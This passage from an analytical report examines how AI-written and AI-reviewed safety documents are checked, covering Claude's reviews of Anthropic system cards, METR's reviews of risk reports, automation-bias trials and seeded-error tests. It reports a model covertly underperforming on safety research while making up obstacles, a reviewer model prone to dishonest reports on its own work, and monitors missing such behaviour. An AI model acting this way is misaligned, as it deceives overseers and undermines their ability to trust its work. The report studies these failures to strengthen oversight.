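| Access | Near-final draft of the alignment chapter, many Slack channels, subagents | The same |
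| Verdict | Broadly accurate and candid | Fair, with no material misrepresentations |
| Gaps named | No test for training-gaming; evidence on early stopping not connected; one claim to confirm for the released version | A pattern of "approval-shortcutting"; more regressions in narrow categories of harm than the prose conveyed; one passage gentler than the internal wording; a missing caveat about the audit |
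| Did Anthropic change the text? | Not stated; it agreed that better measurements were desirable | Not stated; the review ends by noting that Anthropic had considered the points |

The missing caveat would have helped Anthropic, because most of the bad behaviour that the automated audit flagged in Sonnet 5 had appeared only under adversarial pressure. The reviewer raised a point in the model's favour as well as points against it, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the reviewer was comparing the texts and not just looking for faults.

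The card prints the second version of Claude's Sonnet 5 review. Anthropic explains in a caption that Claude revised the review after a brief conversation with a person about what the chapter was meant to cover. In the first version, Claude was mildly concerned that the chapter did not mention two regressions on guidelines for messages to suicidal users, which Anthropic considers outside the scope of the alignment chapter. Claude had also worried that the chapter had too little about how Sonnet 5 leaked confidential information unprompted. After looking further, Claude decided that Sonnet 5 did this no more often overall than earlier models.

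Claude may have been right to drop both points, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But the company did not print the conversation, so readers can't tell whether the person supplied missing facts or simply objected. Language models sometimes back down when someone objects, as one of the compliance checkers for the EU AI Act did when a user disputed its verdict. It would be safer to print the first review and let the staff reply underneath.

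Anthropic has kept the section in its later cards, including those for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

### What METR found in the August risk report

People outside the company have also reviewed Anthropic's safety documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with a review by its own stress-testing team.

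In May 2026, METR published a more critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR published one review of the text as it stood on April 27, another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see how the expected revision affected METR's criticisms, which they can't do with Claude's reviews.

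Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public text with the private version that METR read. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

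In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that, by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

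The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, so a reviewer looking only for false statements would have let it through. But Anthropic had left out its own doubt, which readers needed to know about because the estimate was so close to 2.

METR could see this because, between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

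Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

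### Whether Claude would have caught it

Claude's reviews in the system cards concern the alignment chapter, so they did not cover Anthropic's judgement on automated research, which is in an earlier chapter. In the Opus 5 card of July 24, for example, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", and Claude's review would not have tested that conclusion.

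Anthropic could also ask Claude to review the chapter on automated research. With access to the right Slack channels, Claude might well find that staff were less sure than the public text suggested, but the Sonnet 5 review gives some reason to doubt that it would press the point. In that review, Claude noticed one passage with wording "somewhat gentler" than the internal version and attributed this to "normal authorial discretion". It did not identify the passage, so readers can't judge whether the difference was trivial. When METR found gentler public wording in the August report, it published what was wrong with it.

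Internal discussion can also mislead a reviewer in the other direction. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the figure doesn't measure how fast the models are improving. A model that took it at face value would have reported that Anthropic understated the acceleration sixfold.

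The human reviews also varied in depth. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they have since come to expect different terms for future work.

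| | Claude on Opus 4.8 | Jurkovic and colleagues on the August report | METR on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Draft chapter and internal discussion | Internal version of the report | Private version, data on unreleased models, interviews |
| Timing | Before publication | About two months after | Nearly 12 weeks after |
| Anthropic's control over the published review | Decided whether and in what form to print it | Could veto or redact it, but did neither | Could redact non-public information |
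| Could readers see that something was missing? | No, Claude itself left out sensitive matters | Yes, the reviewers disclosed the terms and that there were no redactions | Yes, METR disclosed the redactions |

Claude has an advantage in timing because a model can review every draft while there is still time to change it. METR published its finding about the July models in early November, after Anthropic had released several newer ones.

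### Reviewers from one family

Critics object that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one family of models, so when they agree, they may be making the same mistake. For example, Claude models ran the automated audit for the Opus 4.8 card and summarised the training transcripts, and Mythos Preview, one of the audit's investigators, then reviewed the chapter on the results. If Mythos Preview, as an investigator, had failed to think of some way a model might misbehave, it would probably not have noticed the omission as a reviewer.

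The objection is weaker against the review than against the audit. The judge that scores transcripts in the audit has to decide what counts as bad behaviour, so a shared blind spot affects its scores directly. When Claude reviews a draft, it mostly compares the text with what staff wrote on Slack, and the staff are people with their own views. But they formed some of those views by reading summaries that Claude models wrote, so their messages are not fully independent of Claude.

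A reviewer from the same family may also favour its relatives, although an early version of Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than a tenth of a point out of ten on Anthropic's own test. A result in the Opus 4.8 card is more worrying. Anthropic tested whether models report honestly on their own coding work and found that dishonest reports were about five times as common with Mythos Preview, the reviewer, as with Opus 4.8, the subject of the report. Reviewing somebody else's draft is a different task, and a model has less reason to cover up failures that aren't its own, but anyone choosing a reviewer would still want to see its record on honest reporting first.

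Anthropic could get a second opinion from another company's model, but that might mean sending its private discussions to a competitor. An open-weight model would avoid the problem, because Anthropic could run it on its own computers, as the researchers did with the agent that drafted cases from Catalink's confidential files. It would probably be a weaker reviewer than Claude, but a person could still check the points where the two disagreed.

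### The company's control over the review

Anthropic chose the question, the material and the form of publication. It is fairly open in its prompt about what it wants, and it publishes the prompt in full except for the note about earlier reviews, which it describes. But the wording assumes good faith. Anthropic told the reviewer that it wanted the chapter to be a broadly accurate summary and asked whether it was a fair one. If Anthropic had asked for the strongest case that the chapter misleads readers, the reviewer might have given a different opinion of the same material. Using both prompts would take little more work than using one.

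The choice of material also limits what a review can find. Claude compared the chapter with staff discussion, so it could notice when the chapter left out a concern that staff had raised, but it was much less likely to notice something that nobody had raised. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that, over about eleven months, it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its filters against biological weapons. A reviewer reading Slack would have found a lapse like that only if somebody had mentioned it. Similarly, if staff sincerely believed Anthropic's first explanation of the three break-ins, which the company later withdrew, a comparison with their messages would have supported it.

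Because a company controls what it publishes, it could run a review, correct the draft, run the review again and print only the last result. This is a good way to improve a document, but readers would then learn less from the printed verdict than they might think. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic disclosed that the review had an earlier version. It could routinely report the number of runs and what changed between them.

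A favourable verdict is less reliable the more often the reviewer would also approve a misleading chapter. Suppose that one draft chapter in ten is seriously misleading, and that the reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones.

| Share of misleading chapters that the reviewer approves | Chance that an approved chapter is misleading |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1% |
| 60% | About 7% |
| 95% | 10%, the same as before the review |

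For the middle row, 6% of all chapters are misleading and approved (0.1 × 0.6), and 85.5% are sound and approved (0.9 × 0.95), so the chance that an approved chapter is misleading is 6/91.5, or about 7%. The reviews in the Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cards were both favourable, and neither card gives a figure for how often the reviewer misses a serious problem. Anthropic could measure this by planting misstatements in old drafts and running the reviewer on them.

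There are good replies to these objections. Outside reviewers depend on what the company hands over, whereas Claude can search the conversations in which staff argued about what to write. Its reviews also give the public new information. The review in the Sonnet 5 card discloses that staff had flagged a pattern called "approval-shortcutting", and the one in the Opus 4.8 card discloses that staff had linked early stopping to evidence that the model knew it was taking a short cut. Outsiders can now ask about both points, even if Anthropic changed nothing in either chapter.

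The section's regular appearance also puts some pressure on the company, since people would ask why if Anthropic dropped it from a future card. Although Anthropic selects what to print, it has printed criticism, including one point that it conceded. METR is more independent because it controls its own conclusions and accepts no payment for its work, though KSL notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Outside reviewers can more easily contradict the company in public, while Claude is better placed to catch an omission before publication. Anthropic needs both, because a finding like METR's depends on a reviewer that can risk displeasing the company.

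### Bad work that looks like good work

All of this assumes that the reviewer is trying. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, 2026, gives a reason to check. OpenAI's staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and making up obstacles during safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on improving a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without telling anyone that it was doing worse work.

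The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. It did find that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as training models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been the right response to many of them. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Reviewing a system card is less likely to cause this problem, since the task is to check that a company is being honest. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed almost no gap, so the problem can appear in a new model without warning. Claude Mythos Preview may have reviewed diligently in May and June, but the next model to do the job might not.

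The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude come closer to the question. The institute has Claude models work as research agents on safety tasks and looks for sabotage, and it found no spontaneous sabotage by Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tracks how often its models refuse to help with legitimate safety research, and reported that Opus 4.8 refused less than any other recent model. Refusals are easy to see, and clear sabotage leaves evidence in the transcript. A model that just tries less hard leaves very little evidence, and OpenAI needed matched tasks to show that GPT-6 Astra was doing this. The institute's result is therefore better evidence against sabotage than against quiet underperformance. It also concerns Opus 4.8, whereas Mythos Preview did the reviewing.

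Nobody could detect a gap of this size by reading the reviews themselves. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 10% from a true rate of 16%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about this many items in each condition:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

The Opus 4.8 review listed three gaps and the Sonnet 5 review listed four. If a less diligent reviewer had found evidence of five gaps and mentioned only three, the review would have looked much the same to readers.

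Anthropic could run the matched test on its reviewer. It would prepare two versions of each old chapter, with equivalent planted errors, and present one as a safety assessment of a Claude model and the other as, say, an assessment of a software product. With ten errors in each chapter, it would need about 49 chapters of each kind. If the reviewer found clearly fewer errors in the safety versions, Anthropic would know not to rely on it. The test would work only if the reviewer treated the chapters as real drafts.

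An easier precaution would be to ask the reviewer to list, along with its opinion, the claims it checked, the channels it searched, the messages it relied on and anything it chose not to check. Much of that list would be too sensitive to publish, but Anthropic's staff, or an outside evaluator with access to the company, could follow up a sample of the entries.

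## How people review machine-written documents

When a model drafts or checks a safety document, a person usually has to approve it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer has to find the errors in fluent, orderly text that is mostly right. Most of what researchers know about how well people do this comes from experiments with doctors and programmers.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Suppose a model drafted the case for M. A reviewer who knows that the biology trial tested older models, but still approves the sub-claim about novices, has made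 a commission error. A reviewer who never asks whether M could help an attacker find a laboratory, because the draft doesn't mention it, has made an omission error. Omission errors are harder to catch in a document because nothing on the page is wrong.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance on machines mainly to how people divide their attention, rather than to carelessness. When a machine is usually right, people have little reason to watch it closely.

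Relying on a good machine can also be sensible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. The published figures give this breakdown of the 736 first answers:

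| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Both rates are about 64%, which Chanda and colleagues regard as fairly discriminating reliance rather than blind deference. But a physician who always copied CORA would have been right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5%, so on average these physicians trusted it too little.

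Copying answers from a system like CORA is a good way to answer exam questions, but a reviewer who approves them all finds none of the 92 wrong ones. If a developer counts a human review as a separate check on a machine's draft, the review should be judged by how the reviewer performs when the draft is wrong.

### Doctors and planted errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether deliberate errors in a language model's recommendations would affect physicians' diagnoses. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.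 Half got the recommendations as the model wrote them, and half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who was in which group.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on the three cases without errors, it lowered them by about 28 points on the other three. Looking at the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of each group did so.

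The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without a model, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, the physicians had more reason to become suspicious than someone reviewing a mostly sound document.

An older experiment with mammograms suggests that people may accept a machine's wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were only categories, with no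 fluent text to make them more convincing.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A program that compared doctors' notes could hardly distinguish those written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, which suggests the doctors were not just copying. But nobody planted errors, so the trial didn't test how they would have handled bad advice.

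### Programmers, auditors and the missing trials

Reviewing code is closer to reviewing a safety document, because the reviewer judges somebody else's finished work. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change to a program and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. This is a concern for safety cases, whose most complicated passages are often the most important. The pattern is probably general, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of the medical research, also concludes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

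A machine's comments also influence where reviewers look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes a 2024 experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without a model's review to start from. They adopted 89% of the issues the model raised and concentrated on the places it had flagged, which could lead them to miss errors elsewhere in the program. They saved no time. But comments may not always have this effect. In an earlier experiment with 85 developers, Çalikli and Bacchelli found that an existing comment steered later reviewers only when it concerned a type of bug that people don't normally consider.

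People who audit AI systems face a similar trade-off. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for ways to make a generative model misbehave, with and without a tool that suggested scenarios. They found significantly more problems with the tool, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But 33 of them used only the tool's scenarios, so they would have missed any problem those scenarios didn't lead to.

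There seems to be no comparable trial with lawyers or financial auditors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments with wrong model answers, and the one closest to law used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Answering such questions is very different from checking a contract or accounts.

There also appears to be no controlled trial of people reviewing safety cases, whether written by a machine or a person. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes the nearest experiment, which tested whether notation influences the structure of an argument, and so concerned writing rather than reviewing. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that evidence has not settled whether safety cases work and are worth their cost. The figures from doctors and programmers are therefore only a rough guide.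 A safety engineer has more time than the physicians in Pakistan and can ask to see the original records, but a safety case is far longer and seldom has a single right answer.

### When the explanation comes with the work

A coding agent usually submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that these explanations weaken human review. The group, which includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, used public documents to model a generic AI company and analysed how it would use a coding agent internally. Their method, FRAM, looks for ways that ordinary variation in several steps can combine to cause an accident even though no step fails.

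Carlucci and colleagues see the weak point as the moment when somebody accepts or rejects the agent's code. This decision should draw on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and a risk score from a monitoring system. But companies monitor their agents after a session ends. At OpenAI the result arrives about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, so the reviewer may have decided by then. The agent's explanation is already available, and Carlucci and colleagues think that reviewers who read it before or alongside the code end up confirming what the agent meant to do instead of judging what it did. They call this "rationale-anchored review" and argue that it affects careful reviewers too, because time pressure doesn't cause it.

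Carlucci and colleagues inferred this effect from public descriptions and did not measure it. They write that only the developers have the data to show how strong it is. Their method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately writes a misleading explanation.

Safety cases are especially exposed to this problem because their argument explains why the evidence is enough. Reviewers can't ignore the argument, but they can read the evidence first. A reviewer who reads the biology trial before the case for M will probably wonder what the trial shows about newer models, while one who starts with the case will more likely look in the trial for the sentence the case cites.

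Experiments on explanations give this worry some support. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had to judge whether each answer was correct and earned money for judging well. Five groups of 25 people saw different material. Their published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

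| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Also an explanation in its favour | 75% | 58% |
| Also the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Also a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Also arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little harsh, because the explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. They also conclude that only the arguments for and against really improved people's judgement, but the group that saw the full reasoning was just as accurate overall (60.4%). Each group made only about 100 judgements on wrong answers, so even the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance.

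In the CORA study, physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no supporting source, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Part of this difference may arise because physicians whom CORA had already persuaded rated its sources more generously. Citations were still a useful signal overall, since CORA was right far more often when its sources seemed to support it. The danger for a safety document is a real source that only seems to support the claim, like the trial in the case for M.

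### Which remedies help

Reviewers are already short of time, which limits what a company can ask of them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 140 of 202 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the machine's helps less than one might expect. In the CORA study, all the physicians answered before seeing the machine's answer, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate, saw an AI system's, and then made a final one. Their first estimate influenced the final one only slightly more than the system's did, and time pressure increased the system's influence. Recording reviewers' first views does let a manager see where they changed their minds and ask why.

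The argument for forming a view first is stronger for omission errors. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models a safety engineer who alone would find 85% of the hazards in a system, and a machine that would find 65%. An engineer who starts from the machine's list mostly checks it, thinks within its categories, drops some hazards because the machine didn't list them, and gets less time for the job. Siddique assumes that these effects multiply the engineer's ability by 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so that the engineer finds only 8.6% of the hazards the machine missed:

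0.85 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086, so the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68%

If the engineer makes a list first and the machine then adds to it, Siddique's formula predicts that they will find about 90% of the hazards. Siddique says the multipliers are illustrative and calls for controlled studies to measure them. According to the formula, an engineer who starts from the machine's list does at least as well as one working alone once the machine finds about 84% of the hazards by itself. Siddique's paper puts this threshold at 74%, which does not follow from its formula. Current AI models may find more than Siddique's figure of 65%, but nobody has measured that either.

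Writing a complete hazard analysis before reading the machine's would take about as long as doing without the machine. To save time, reviewers could first read only the top claim and the description of the system, then write down what evidence they would need and what could go wrong. This would also give them some of the understanding that Bloomfield wants people to keep.

The best direct evidence is for highlighting doubtful passages. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a score, shown with a traffic light, that averaged the ratings of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95%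 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings may work less well in real reviews. People planted the errors, so the three rating models had a fair chance of spotting them. But if the models share a false belief, they will mark it green when it should be red. Highlighting also can't show that a passage is missing. If reviewers concentrate on flagged passages, as the developers did, they may read the rest less carefully.

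It also matters how software chooses what to highlight. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), the experiment with LSAT questions, highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. This is an unreliable way to find doubtful facts, because a model can give a high probability to a false number and a low one to a correct word that has synonyms. The experiment also tried a general disclaimer, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Palod and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding less over-reliance but no better judgement about when to rely on the model. Inconsistencies are a more promising target for highlighting. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. In a safety document, software could highlight places where the summary contradicts the body.

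Managers can also require reviewers to write an objection before approving a document. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety documents. The closest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' work with model-written arguments for and against, and from research on measures that make people think before they accept an answer. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such measures reduce over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. If reviewers become more suspicious of everything, they will spend time rechecking sound passages. An objection required for every document may also become a formality.

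Reviewers should probably be able to say that they could not verify something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%, but made people more likely to override wrong advice. A review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would add to the pressure to pick an answer.

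Hiding that a machine wrote a document seems to have little value. In the experiment with 385 participants, labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as a language model's work. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for up to 60% longer but did not read them more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers did not count the bugs the practitioners found, so the extra time may not have helped them find more.

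*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the evidence on labelling machine-written work as mixed. It cites an earlier study in which telling developers that a model had written the code improved some of their checking. A company is better off disclosing that a machine completed the citations, because reviewers then know to open them.

Nobody seems to have tested rotating reviewers. The idea is reasonable because a new reviewer has not spent months seeing the same machine get things right, whereas the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But new reviewers need time to learn the system, and they are less likely to notice that a claim has changed since the last version. Having an experienced reviewer and a newcomer read the same document separately would partly avoid these problems, but it would require two reviews.

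### The seeded-error test

A company doesn't have to guess how well its reviewers work. It can plant errors in a document and count how many they find. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for judging scientific work with AI, in which people establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error, and compare reviewers who get a neutral request with reviewers who get an explicit request to audit. For a safety document, the procedure could be:

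1. Choose a document that the reviewers have not seen, and store a clean copy.
2. Have somebody who will not take part in the review write the errors, recording the place and the correct text of each. Include invented sources, altered numbers, results from a different model, steps that do not follow, and deleted caveats.
3. Plant the errors far enough apart that finding one does not give away another.
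4. Give the document to the reviewers with their usual instructions and their usual amount of time. If there are enough reviewers, tell a second group that the document contains errors. The difference between the groups shows how much the usual review misses because nobody expects to find anything.
5. Ask the reviewers to give the place and the reason for each error. Don't count a planted error as found if the reason is wrong.
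6. Check every other error they report against the records, and count the real ones.
7. Remove all the planted errors, and compare the result with the clean copy before anyone signs or cites the document.

Suppose the company plants 40 errors and the reviewers find 26 of them, along with 13 real errors. The detection rate is 26/40, or 65%. If the reviewers found real errors at the same rate, then

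total real errors ≈ 13 / 0.65 = 20

so about 7 real errors are still in the document. With 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 78%. Dividing 13 by each end gives a total between about 17 and 26, so between 4 and 13 real errors remain hidden.

This range is still too narrow, because the count of 13 also depends partly on chance. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 65% would find 13 of 20 errors on average, but could easily find 11 or 15. Allowing for both sources of chance widens the range for the total to roughly 14 to 30.

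The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and this assumption matters more than luck. If reviewers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, they find 32.5% of them, so the total is 40 and 27 are still hidden. People tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, such as a wrong digit, while the real errors in a finished document are ones its authors have already missed. It helps to reuse mistakes from earlier documents, such as the quotation that Anthropic credited to the wrong model. But somebody eventually noticed those mistakes, so the estimate will probably still be too low.

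The test can also show whether a remedy works, which no published trial does for safety cases. A company could have one group of reviewers write down their expectations before opening the document while another group reviews it as usual. It would need about 135 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 80% in the share found, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Four reviewers per group with 40 errors each would be enough if all reviewers were equally good. But reviewers differ, and one unusually careful person could make a useless remedy look effective, so the company should have the same people review one document each way, with half of them using the remedy first.

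## How the volume of documents affects their quality

Reviewers can only find errors on pages they read, and some AI developers now publish more pages than most readers can get through. The growth is easiest to see in Anthropic's system cards.

| System card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 232 |
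| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | About 210 |

The lengths of the two April cards come from the blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026). Anthropic also published cards between those in the table. According to a forum discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, 61 days passed between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and that card. Opus 4.7 followed after 9 days, Opus 4.8 after another 42, and Fable 5 after another 12. Even without the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic published 795 pages in the nine weeks from the Mythos Preview card to Fable 5. At three minutes a page, just reading them without checking anything would take a full working week.

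Few people read these cards as closely as Zvi Mowshowitz, and he no longer reads all of them in full. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he notes that the Opus 4.7 card arrived less than a week after he had finished writing about Mythos Preview. By June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he was leaving out parts of the 319-page Fable 5 card. At some point, he writes, "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things".

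In an important passage of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that it would weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing frontier models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic buried the disclosure, but readers found it, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. A public card has many readers, and only one of them has to notice a bad passage. A safety case that stays inside a company may have only four or five readers, who could all skip the same passage.

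Length doesn't show that a machine wrote a document. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and engineers were producing files of that size long before language models could help. If easier drafting were the main reason for the length of Anthropic's cards, they would probably have kept growing as the models became better writers, but the Fable 5.1 card is about a third shorter than the Fable 5 card.

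### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers worried about excessive paperwork long before AI, and their standard example is the loss of a British military aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely touched a hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before.

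The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. According to Haddon-Cave's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed it over with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both.

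At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The defence ministry's project team did not read them carefully either, and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Before the sign-off, the entry for H73 showed that its assessment was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as a form to complete. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) therefore takes his findings as support for safety cases when they are used effectively, but acknowledges critics of the whole approach, such as the engineer Nancy Leveson.

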